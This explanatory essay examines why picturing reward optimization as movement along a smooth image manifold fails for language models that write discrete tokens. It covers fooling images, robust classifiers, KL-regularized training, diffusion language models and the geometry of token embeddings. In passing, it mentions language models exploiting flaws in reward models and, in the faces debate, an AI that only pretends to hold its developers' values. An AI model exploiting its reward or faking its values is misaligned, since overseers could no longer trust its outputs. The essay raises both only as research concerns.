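# Why intuitions about optimizing images fail for text made of discrete tokens

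## How optimization works on images, and why people apply the picture to language models

Reward optimization means changing a system, or one of its outputs, to raise a numerical score. Once a language model has learned to imitate text, developers train it further so that its responses score higher on some measure of what people want. The score never quite matches what people care about, so as it rises, the output may stay ordinary and get better, or it may turn into something strange that happens to score well.

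People often think about optimizing text by analogy with computer vision, where researchers have optimized images against learned scores for years and anyone can look at the results. In this view, natural images form a smooth surface inside a much larger space, the slope of the score shows which way to move, and a model of natural images keeps the result on the surface. But a language model writes in tokens, which are units such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. It chooses each token from a fixed list, its vocabulary, and no token in that list lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

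### Photographs in the space of all images

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it. A photograph of a face can change in only a limited number of ways and still be a photograph of a face. The head can turn, the light can move, or the hair can grow, and each change can happen in small steps with a plausible photograph at every step. Researchers usually suppose that natural data lie near a smooth surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

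At any point on such a surface, some directions run along it, but far more lead off it. Making the light in a photograph slightly warmer is a step along the surface, while adding faint static is a step off it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) base their mathematics on this picture. They say explicitly that they assume image data lie on a manifold and expect that manifold to be fairly smooth.

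### Climbing a classifier's score

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each of a list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Every operation in the network is differentiable, so one can compute the rate at which the goldfish score changes as any pixel value changes. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is the list of these rates for all pixel values. Gradient ascent computes the gradient, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

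Optimizing an image against an ordinary classifier raises the score without improving the picture. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, describe the resulting changes as imperceptible and meaningless. A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after optimization, though the classifier now labels it "goldfish" with near certainty. An image that began as static can reach the same score and still look like static. Both are fooling images, which a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence although a person sees nothing of that class in them.

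High dimensionality explains a good part of this. If the score has even a slight slope for each of 150,528 values, tiny coordinated changes to all of them add up to a large change in the score. Training did little to flatten those slopes, because the training images were all photographs and the slopes mostly point away from photographs. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes two gradient-based searches. The first finds a network with low error on the training images, and an adversary then uses the second to find images on which the network's error is high.

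The same essay discusses a toy problem that complicates the surface picture. The data are points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. The trained network was almost always right, but its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid. Parts of that ellipsoid lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network mislabeled some points exactly on a sphere, and a search confined to the data surface could have found them.

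Researchers have two ways of getting recognizable images from gradient ascent. One is to train the classifier adversarially. During training, an attack called projected gradient descent alters each image within a small permitted distance to increase the classifier's error, and the classifier learns to label the altered image correctly. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Ilyas, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from ordinary images and used gradient ascent to raise the class scores of a network trained this way, producing images that resembled members of the target class. The team used the same classifier and plain gradient ascent, without fine-grained tuning, for a range of image synthesis and editing tasks.

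The other way leaves the classifier alone and restricts the image by means of a generative prior, a model of natural data that keeps an optimized output natural. One such model is the generator of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and it learns to do so in competition with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell its images from real ones. One can then search over the short list of numbers instead of over pixels, and every candidate is something the generator can draw. Another is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise from static step by step. There the classifier's gradient can nudge each step. The rule behind this is a line of probability theory: for an image x and a class y,

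p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step's direction adds a term that points toward natural images to one that points toward the class. Some methods combine the two remedies. Kawar and colleagues guide a diffusion model with a robust classifier, and *MAGIC* (2022) uses a GAN to narrow down the images that a "quasi-robust" classifier would accept. A quasi-robust classifier is trained against very small alterations so that it keeps most of its accuracy.

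### Why robust classifiers have meaningful gradients

Robustness training only requires a classifier's output to stay steady under small changes to its input, yet it also makes the classifier usable for drawing. The immediate reason is that the classifier's gradients trace the parts of an image that matter to a person, such as the outline of the bird in a photograph of a bird, whereas an ordinary classifier's gradients look like noise. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients.

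Srinivas and colleagues explain it by what they call off-manifold robustness. A small random nudge to a photograph has a part along the data manifold and a part at right angles to it. A classifier is off-manifold robust if the part at right angles accounts for only a small share of the expected squared change in its output. For very small nudges, the change in output is the slope in the direction of the nudge times the nudge's size, so this share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A classifier is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold, which is their first theorem. They argue that robustness training produces this property because a classifier loses accuracy if it stops responding to changes along the manifold, which can turn one class into another. It doesn't need off-manifold sensitivity to stay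 accurate, so training removes that first.

Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues fit this account. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using several robustness methods at many strengths, and estimated the directions of the manifold with a separate network. With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, as expected if fooling images lie in those off-manifold directions. As the strength rose, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about constant. Past a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. At an intermediate strength, the gradients came closest to the direction in which a diffusion model would move an image to make it more natural. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robustness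 training must behave this way, and they use the diffusion model in place of an ideal classifier, which nobody has. Still, their account is the best available explanation of why a gradient sometimes leads along the manifold, and it makes clear that this property comes from a particular kind of training and that not every learned score has it.

### Language models and the KL-regularized objective

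A language model represents each token in the text so far by an embedding (a vector of numbers) and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. In reward training, this distribution is called the policy, and the model before reward training is called the base model.

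The score usually comes from a reward model. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network on their choices to give any response a single number. This number, a proxy reward, stands in for the response's true utility, which is the quality the developers mean to measure. The people comparing responses do not fully agree on what that quality is. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68 percent of the time in one and 72 percent in the other.

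If a developer trains the policy only to maximize expected reward, the best policy produces the single highest-scoring response every time, or spreads its probability over several responses if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to it, because the objective does not reward variety. Experimenters have seen this tendency in translation, summarization, dialogue and several other tasks, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

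The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model. With r(x) for the reward of response x, π for the policy and π₀ for the base model, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

and both expectations run over responses drawn from the policy. The second quantity is the KL divergence, in natural-log units or nats. It measures how much likelier the policy makes its own responses than the base model did, on average over those responses, and since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum over them. The coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure has to earn.

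This objective has an exact optimum:

π*(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting log π₀(x) + r(x)/β = log π*(x) + log Z into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

A small example shows the effect of changing β alone. Suppose the base model makes response A 100 times as likely as response B, but the reward model scores B one point higher. At β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of B relative to A by e, about 2.7, so A is still about 37 times as likely as B. At β = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so B becomes about 220 times as likely as A.

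Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the base model updated to account for the reward. Training with the KL penalty is then variational inference, which approximates that posterior with a network. Another way to sample from a posterior of this sort is to draw responses from the base model and discard the unacceptable ones. The Bayesian reading separates aiming at the wrong distribution from aiming at the right one and approximating it badly, two failures that are easy to confuse. It also explains why the penalty preserves fluency and diversity, since the prior is a factor in the target. It does not protect against a wrong reward. Korbak and colleagues note, as a limitation, that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as image classifiers are, and that a language model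 trained against a reward model can exploit them.

The optimum, π*, has the same form as the rule for guided image generation: a model of natural data multiplied by a factor that favours the desired outputs. This shared form is a large part of why people so readily think of the image picture. But the formula for π* contains no surface and no gradient with respect to x. It reweights a list of responses, and would work equally well if no two of them were neighbours in any sense.

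### The dispute over faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses image generators to question part of the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that human value is fragile, meaning that if a formal statement of what people want leaves out one component, such as boredom, the future that scores best may consist of one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replied that human faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators do not leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of generated faces were blatantly misshapen, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She argued that a person might omit a component when writing a description from memory, whereas a system that learns from a great deal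 of data makes small errors throughout, and more data makes them smaller. She allowed for one serious exception, a system that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that works on AI risk, replied on Twitter that he was waiting for the "maximally-facelike" image to look human. He granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but objected that if one asks them for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face. A commenter who sided with him in the online discussion of Grace's essay argued that this matters because someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest on quality, not the most typical one. This requires a measure of quality that stays accurate while a search optimizes for it, which is much harder to build than a model of typical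 essays.

Other commenters answered that nobody makes faces this way, because generators sample. Even a GAN's most probable output, in the sense of setting all its random inputs to their most likely value, is an ordinary face. One commenter argued that diffusion models settle the question, because more compute in training or sampling makes their images more realistic rather than more extremely face-like. On this view, one gets a good essay by sampling from the distribution of good essays, which requires both a model of essays and a way to score their quality. The same commenter conceded that maximizing the score alone gives poor results, and that diffusion models used for planning produce less realistic plans when the score is given more weight.

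Soares's defender replied that guiding a diffusion model with a classifier is like training a language model for essay quality with a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the output realistic by giving up some quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, which are common in the training data. But the defender predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would make bad or nightmarish faces under a classifier's guidance, however one adjusted it. In a separate conversation about Grace's essay, two of her readers agreed that images also differ from plans because people can judge a picture of a face almost without error, but not the consequences of a plan.

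The image experiments partly support both sides. Soares is right about ordinary classifiers, where optimization ends in fooling images. The robust classifier of Santurkar and colleagues, where it ends in something recognizable, is a weak counterexample because projected gradient descent keeps the image within a set distance of its starting point, so the experiment doesn't explore the maximum. Grace's defenders are right that sampling from a good generator avoids the problem. A language model under the KL-regularized objective falls between sampling and maximizing. With a large β it behaves much like a sampler from the base model, and as β approaches zero it approaches a maximizer of the reward, so we can't tell from the faces argument alone which of the two a given model will resemble.

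Applying the image picture to language models requires three assumptions about text. The first is that valid outputs form a connected surface, so that a series of small changes leads from one acceptable response to another, even though the smallest possible change to a text replaces a whole token. The second is that a gradient leads along that surface, which for images is true only of classifiers trained in the right way. The third is that staying near the prior keeps the output good as well as natural, although the network that sorted points on two spheres made mistakes on the data surface itself.

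## Valid text as separate points rather than a connected surface

### Pixel levels and token numbers

A stored photograph is discrete, as text is, so the common contrast between continuous images and discrete text isn't quite right. Each colour value in the photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are only finitely many 224 by 224 images. A program that optimizes an image treats these values as continuous and rounds them at the end. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level out of 256, which is too little to see. This tolerance for small changes also lets researchers fine-tune image diffusion models on a reward by sending gradients back through the image.

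Pixel values have a meaningful order. A red value of 141 looks almost exactly like 140, and 150 looks more like 140 than 200 does. Tokens are also numbered, by their place in the vocabulary, but these numbers are only labels. Token 5,001 may have nothing in common with token 5,000, and a developer could shuffle the vocabulary before training without losing anything. Raising a token's number by one therefore replaces it with an arbitrary word or fragment.

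Embeddings give tokens a measure of similarity, because training tends to place tokens with similar uses close together. But words with opposite meanings can also end up close together, because they often occur in the same contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also occupies only 50,000 points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A point between two embeddings corresponds to no token, and rounding it to the nearest one may produce the wrong word.

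### What one token can do to a sentence

In the sentence "The bridge is now safe to cross," replacing "now" with "currently" preserves the meaning, replacing it with "not" reverses the meaning, and replacing it with "of" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Each edit changes only one word, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the content has changed. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of token as a jump, whereas image diffusion relies on changes that can be arbitrarily small.

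"The bridge is now safe to cross" and "The bridge is not safe to cross" differ by only one token, so no sentence lies halfway between them. "The bridge is probably safe to cross" is a whole token away from both, even though its meaning may seem to fall between theirs.

Mixing longer sentences works no better. Jin and colleagues imagine a language with two equally common sentences, "He likes apple" and "I play tennis". A model that has learned this language perfectly gives each of the two possible words at each position a probability of one half. If a program draws the three words independently, it produces eight combinations equally often, and six of them are new. One of these, "He likes tennis", happens to be good English, but "I likes tennis" is wrong because its words don't fit together, even though each is reasonable on its own.

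Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel also fails to produce a natural photograph, because the result is a double exposure. But a curved path along the data manifold connects many pairs of photographs, such as two views of a turning head. Texts can only be connected by a series of whole-token edits. Sometimes every text along the way is a good sentence, as when "The bridge is safe" becomes "The bridge was safe" and then "The road was safe". Valid texts are therefore not isolated from one another, but the steps between them can't be made arbitrarily small, and each may change what the text claims.

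### Diffusion on a toy language

If valid texts are separate points, a method that depends on moving smoothly through space should have trouble with them. Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues (2026), in *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data*, tested this with a language small enough to list in full. It has 16 tokens, and every sequence is 8 tokens long. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and each of those into two tokens. Each of these seven expansions has four alternatives, which the researchers compare to synonyms. This gives 4⁷ = 16,384 valid sequences out of 16⁸ (about 4.3 billion) possible ones, or one in 262,144.

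The team gave each token an embedding of two numbers, which turns a sequence into a point in 16 dimensions. They then applied diffusion as they would to an image, adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to valid sequences and training a small network to predict the clean sequence from the noisy one. They trained the network on half of the valid sequences until it could also generate sequences from the other half. To generate a sequence, the standard sampler, DDPM, starts from pure noise. At each step, it moves part of the way toward the network's prediction and adds a little fresh noise.

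Because the researchers had the full list of valid sequences, they could also calculate the best possible prediction for any noisy point. This is the average of all valid sequences, each weighted by the probability that the noisy point came from it. The sampler produced a valid sequence every time with these exact predictions, but only 79 percent of the time with the trained network. The failures therefore come from the network's small errors, which the gaps between valid points make more harmful, and not from the gaps alone.

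To see why, consider how densely the noisy data fill the space. If N is the number of valid sequences x₀, the density at noise level t is

p(x) = (1/N) · Σ Normal(x; a·x₀, σ²), with a² + σ² = 1

This is a sum of N bell-shaped humps of width σ, each centred on a shrunken copy of a valid sequence. When noise is high, σ is large, a is small and the humps merge into one. As the noise decreases, they separate. The sum of two equal humps has two peaks, or modes, once their centres are more than 2σ apart. At a distance of 10σ, the density midway between them is less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at either peak.

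Shabalin and colleagues measured this splitting by checking whether the density dips on the straight line between pairs of partly denoised points. Time runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (clean). At the start, all pairs shared one mode. The share of pairs in the same mode dropped rapidly between 0.4 and 0.1, and near 0 each mode had shrunk to a single valid sequence. Runs that would end correctly were practically indistinguishable from those that would end incorrectly until about 0.5. The two groups separated between 0.5 and 0.4, and the incorrect runs then passed through regions whose density was several orders of magnitude lower.

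A sample gets trapped in such a region when an imperfect prediction or an unlucky draw of noise leaves it between two modes. Noisy versions of valid sequences rarely fall there, so training included almost no points like this, and the network's next prediction is unreliable. The sampler's steps are short and shrink as the noise decreases, so the sample ends between valid sequences, and rounding turns it into an invalid one. Shabalin and colleagues argue that this rarely happens with images, because small prediction errors don't push a sample off the data manifold.

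They checked the timing by stopping runs partway and finishing each one several times with different noise. When the clock had counted down to 0.05, the new continuations repaired nothing because the sequence was already almost complete. When runs were stopped at 0.4 or earlier, nearly every large enough set of continuations contained a valid sequence.

Three remedies reduce the errors. Minimum Bayes-risk decoding finishes a run several times from an intermediate point and keeps the result that most resembles the others. Self-conditioning gives the network its own previous prediction as an extra input, so that successive predictions stay close together and one bad noisy point matters less. At each step, q-sampling discards the current position and adds fresh noise to the predicted clean sequence, so a sample stuck in a gap can move further away. In the toy language, all three raised the share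 of valid sequences but reduced their variety, because a sampler that avoids the gaps also misses some valid sequences.

### The same remedies on real text and on images

Shabalin and colleagues then tried the remedies on ordinary English, using short stories and Wikipedia text. They used two diffusion models that represent each token by a fixed embedding, and a third whose token vectors also depend on the surrounding words. These context-dependent vectors vary more smoothly, so the team expected fewer gaps. The scores below use Mauve, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones. Higher scores are better.

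| Model and representation | Stories, plain sampler | Stories, self-conditioning and q-sampling | Wikipedia, plain sampler | Wikipedia, self-conditioning and q-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM, token embeddings | 16.2 | 81.6 | 1.2 | 36.4 |
| TEncDM, token embeddings | 12.5 | 62.7 | 3.1 | 53.5 |
| TEncDM, context-dependent vectors | 67.1 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 88.4 |

The smoother representation made the largest difference when the sampler had no other help, as the account predicts. It solved less of the problem for longer texts. On web pages of 512 tokens, the context-dependent model scored only 20.8 with the plain sampler, compared with 73.2 with the remedies. The remedies did not help with translation, where the source sentence already determines most of the output. The team's explanation is that the source sentence keeps the sampler out of the gaps between valid texts.

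The same remedies did not help with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the plain sampler had a Fréchet inception distance of 8.47. This metric measures the gap between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Using q-sampling for only the last 2.5 percent of the process raised the distance to 37.40 and made the images visibly too smooth. Self-conditioning raised it to 16.48. Individual images became more typical, but together they covered less of the variety in the data.

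In another control, the team cut CIFAR-10 photographs into quarters and built new images from the pieces, counting only certain combinations as valid. This made the rules about content discrete while leaving the pixels continuous. Self-conditioning again produced more valid results without a comparable loss of variety, and q-sampling again traded variety for validity. The discreteness that causes the difficulty is therefore in all-or-nothing rules about content, which apply throughout text but only to some parts of images. An image generator presumably faces a small version of the same difficulty when it must draw five fingers on a hand or spell a word correctly on a sign.

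These experiments concern a method borrowed from work on images. An ordinary language model picks an actual token at every step, so its output is never between two words and can't get stuck there. It can still produce a sentence that breaks the rules of the language by picking a wrong token.

### Do token embeddings lie on a surface?

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface. Its null hypothesis is that the neighbourhood of a given token is smooth and fairly flat.

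The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of the chosen token. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, this count grows roughly as r to the power d, so doubling the radius on a flat sheet quadruples the count. A plot of the log of the count against the log of the radius is then a straight line with slope d. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence that the tokens do not lie on a manifold.

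Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis, the fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows the surface some thickness. A thick sheet of felt looks three-dimensional from close up and two-dimensional from further away, so the slope may fall as the radius grows, but it should never rise. A significant rise rejects this hypothesis too. They applied the test to every token in four openly available models, using a p-value threshold of 0.001.

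| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle, small radius | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In each model, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand. Even one clear violation means the surface cannot be smooth everywhere, and passing the test is not evidence that a token's neighbourhood is smooth. A connected manifold also has the same dimension everywhere, but the estimated dimension varied widely within a model. In Mistral7B, at small radii, it was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

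Many of the irregular tokens are fragments of words or can appear only at the beginning of a word. Several of the tokens that fail even the fibre bundle test are words with more than one role, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities. Training must also contribute, because Llemma7B and Mistral7B share a vocabulary but differ in which tokens are irregular.

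The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A rejection can mean that the surface bends very sharply rather than that it breaks, and the researchers chose the test's range of radii by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The models are also old, with GPT2 dating from 2019. More importantly, the test covers single tokens, not whole texts. Robinson and colleagues do prove that if the set of single tokens is not a manifold, the set of all token sequences cannot be a manifold at every length. But that set contains every possible string, including gibberish, so the proof doesn't show how the valid strings are arranged. The researchers also predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but leave the experiments to future work.

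Embeddings may still have structure despite this result. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) places the result alongside later work that describes a language model's representations as piecewise or stratified manifolds, which are smooth pieces, possibly of different dimensions, joined together. The paper's method relies on locally smooth regions and assumes nothing about the space as a whole.

### Continuous and discrete diffusion language models

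Diffusion language models offer a practical test of whether it matters that valid texts are separate points rather than a connected surface. Continuous models add noise to embeddings or other vectors and turn the result back into tokens at the end. Discrete models corrupt the tokens, by masking them or replacing them with random ones, and learn to restore the originals. If text could be made to behave like images, researchers should be able to apply what they have learned from image generation to the continuous models.

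Its best-known weakness is rounding, the step from vectors back to tokens. Many continuous models round each position separately. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoDAR*, show how much this can cost. Let X be the sequence of generated vectors, Y the sequence of tokens, and H the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in nats. The best decoder that works on one position at a time does worse than the best decoder that works on the whole sequence by

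Σ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) − H(Y | X)

where the sum runs over positions i. The difference is zero only if each vector tells us as much about its own token as the whole sequence does, and the tokens don't depend on one another once the vectors are known.

Suppose the vectors in Jin and colleagues' two-sentence language are so blurred that they carry no information about which sentence was intended. A whole-sequence decoder chooses once between two sentences, so its uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A decoder that works position by position makes a two-way choice three times, for a total of 2.08 nats. The difference of 1.39 nats corresponds to a factor of four, which matches the one-in-four chance that three independent draws produce one of the two original sentences.

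Shen and colleagues then measured how well each kind of decoder recovers tokens from vectors representing known text. With 64 numbers per token, a linear layer that treats each position separately recovered 15 percent of the tokens, while a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that used the whole sequence recovered 84 percent. With 768 numbers per token, the figures were 30 and 92 percent. Larger vectors improve recovery but make the diffusion harder, and the generated text became much worse.

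Their remedy, CoDAR, keeps the diffusion continuous and then uses a transformer to generate the tokens one at a time, conditioned on all the vectors. They measured how varied the text's phrases were and its perplexity under an older language model, GPT2-large. Lower perplexity means that GPT2-large predicts the text better. At its most cautious setting, CoDAR reached a perplexity of 48, against 124 and 130 for two discrete models, but its text was much less varied. At a setting that matched their variety, its perplexity was higher than theirs, at 165, or 148 with a better sampler.

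The remedy also makes the two approaches harder to distinguish, because the decoder that turns vectors into tokens is itself a small, ordinary language model. When Shen and colleagues gave it pure noise, it produced text with a perplexity of 14, lower than the 17 of real training text, though the output was extremely repetitive. Much of CoDAR's fluency may therefore come from the decoder. Its result supports the claim that rounding needs context more strongly than the claim that continuous diffusion has learned to write.

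Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains why its developers chose discrete diffusion for a model with 25.2 billion parameters. Rounding breaks the bounds on likelihood that continuous diffusion provides. Valid tokens also occupy a vanishingly small part of the embedding space, so generation often drifts into empty regions, where the nearest token can be unrelated to anything intended. Rounding at every step limits the drift but gives up much of the flexibility that made the continuous space attractive. The report cites earlier work from Shabalin's group for the drift problem, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation, but it does show that engineers building a large model took the problem seriously.

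DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, about 12 times on average, until the text is clean. This lets it generate roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, although its quality is lower than that of the ordinary language model Google DeepMind built it from. Working with tokens throughout avoids the rounding problem, but the words still have to fit together. Within one revision, the model chooses each token without access to the choices it is making at other positions, which can cause local inconsistencies, according to the DiffusionGemma report. Jin and colleagues found the same weakness in LLaDA, another large discrete model. It gave "brain" a substantial probability at two neighbouring positions, so sampling both at once could produce "brain brain".

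The field has mostly taken the discrete route. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares eight recent systems, all of which corrupt tokens directly. But other 2026 papers make strong claims for the continuous approach. In *ELF*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) keep generation in embedding space until the last step, when the denoising network also produces the tokens. They report better text in fewer steps than leading discrete and continuous models, using 105 million parameters against 170 million for the others. *LangFlow* (2026) also claims that diffusion over embeddings can rival discrete diffusion. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) describes how other researchers have changed the representation, either writing each token as a string of binary digits or diffusing in the latent space of a pretrained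 model.

ELF's result comes from a model more than two hundred times smaller than DiffusionGemma, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at DiffusionGemma's size. The result does rule out the simplest argument against continuous methods, that discreteness makes them unworkable for text. With a good enough network and a good final step, a continuous method can cross the gaps between valid texts. Exact predictions in the toy language also never produced an invalid sequence.

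### Smooth structure inside language models

The image picture has better support inside a language model. To predict the next token, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which can vary continuously. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the geometry of these representations in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The representations varied in about 15 to 22 independent ways, a number called their intrinsic dimension. This was only 1 to 3 percent of the dimensions available, and the curvature changed smoothly. The result is much like photographs lying near a surface, although these models are small and old.

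The paper also divides this smooth space into cells, one for each token, and measures the distance between internal states by how much their predicted probabilities for the next token differ. The favoured token changes only when the internal state crosses from one cell into another, so a continuous change inside the model can have no effect on the text for a while and then change it abruptly.

Other work shows that models use some of these smooth structures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), researchers changed a model's behaviour by moving its internal state gradually between the average representations of different weekdays. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model decides where to break a line, which requires counting, and found that the model represents the count along a curved, one-dimensional path. It also notes that researchers can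 sometimes describe the same mechanism equally well using discrete features or continuous geometry.

Numbers and weekdays are easy cases because they have a natural order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved structures in how models represent probability distributions, but it covers only numerical settings and cautions that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language. It isn't obvious what scale would lead from a valid proof to an invalid one, or from a working program to one that crashes.

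Even where a model's internal states lie on a smooth scale, the model must still choose a discrete token. Suppose an internal state halfway between Wednesday and Thursday gives each day a probability of one half. The model still writes either "Wednesday" or "Thursday". The probability of each text can change by small amounts, though, and reward training adjusts these probabilities.

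## How a reward changes text through sampling and weight updates

### The missing derivative

A program can differentiate a reward model's score with respect to the embeddings of the tokens in a text. In "The bridge is now safe to cross", it can calculate which direction to move the embedding of "now" to raise the score fastest. But a small step in that direction produces a vector that isn't any token's embedding, so the program has to keep "now" or switch to another token, and the slope at "now" may not accurately predict the score after the switch.

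Reward training changes the policy's weights rather than a finished text, but the sampled tokens still change in jumps. A small change to the weights changes each token's probability slightly. A program then draws the token using a random number between 0 and 1. If "now" has a probability of 0.6 and "not" has 0.4, the program might write "now" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If training raises the probability of "now" to 0.61, the token switches from "not" to "now" for numbers between 0.60 and 0.61 and stays the same for all others. As Microsoft's *Boundary-seeking GANs* explains, a discrete output therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and an infinite one at the switch. This leaves no useful derivative to pass from the reward back to the weights.

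The expected reward still changes smoothly. If "now" earns 1 and "not" earns 0, raising the probability of "now" from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.61. Training can therefore follow the gradient of the expected reward, but it has to estimate that gradient without differentiating through the text.

### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, the expected reward is

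J(θ) = Σ π(x) · r(x)

where the sum runs over all possible responses x. The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ r(x) · ∇π(x)

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. There are far too many responses to add up. A program can't yet estimate the sum from the policy's samples either, because the terms aren't weighted by the policy's probabilities. The derivative of a logarithm solves this problem. Since ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x)/π(x), we can replace ∇π(x) with π(x) · ∇log π(x):

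∇J = Σ π(x) · r(x) · ∇log π(x) = E[r(x) · ∇log π(x)]

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the basic method for estimating it. A program draws a batch of responses, scores them, and changes the weights to raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. It never differentiates the reward, so the score can come from a reward model, a person, or a program that checks answers. The division by π(x) makes the update for an unlikely token large, which is one source of numerical problems with rare tokens.

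In practice, the program first subtracts a baseline b, such as the average reward of the batch, from the reward r(x). The difference r(x) − b is called the advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting b reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It doesn't change the expected gradient if b doesn't depend on the response being scored, because probabilities add up to one and so E[∇log π(x)] is zero.

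The estimate stays noisy because each response supplies only one reward. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the reward multiplies every term in that sum equally. If a correct solution happens to open with "Well," the update makes that opening more likely too. Separating the helpful tokens from the accidental ones requires comparing many responses, including correct ones without "Well" and wrong ones with it.

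*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) points out that imitation training is a special case of the same formula. If the reward of a text is its probability in the real data divided by its probability under the policy, the policy's probability cancels and the formula becomes an average of ∇log π(x) over real texts. The good texts then come from the data instead of the policy's own samples, so imitation can teach a model a text that it would never have written. In reward training, the model has to produce that text before it can learn from it.

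### The pathwise gradient in image generators

An image generator can avoid the detour through probabilities. In the simplest case, it computes an average image μ(θ) and adds noise ε from a bell curve, scaled by σ:

x = μ(θ) + σ · ε

Now hold the noise fixed. When the weights change a little, the image changes a little, and the chain rule gives the change in reward. Averaging over the noise gives

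∇J = E[∇ₓr(x) · ∇μ(θ)]

where ∇ₓr(x) is the slope of the reward with respect to the image. This is the pathwise gradient. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, apply it to single denoising steps of a diffusion model. Their title calls it a policy gradient, but it goes through the image and needs the slope of the reward.

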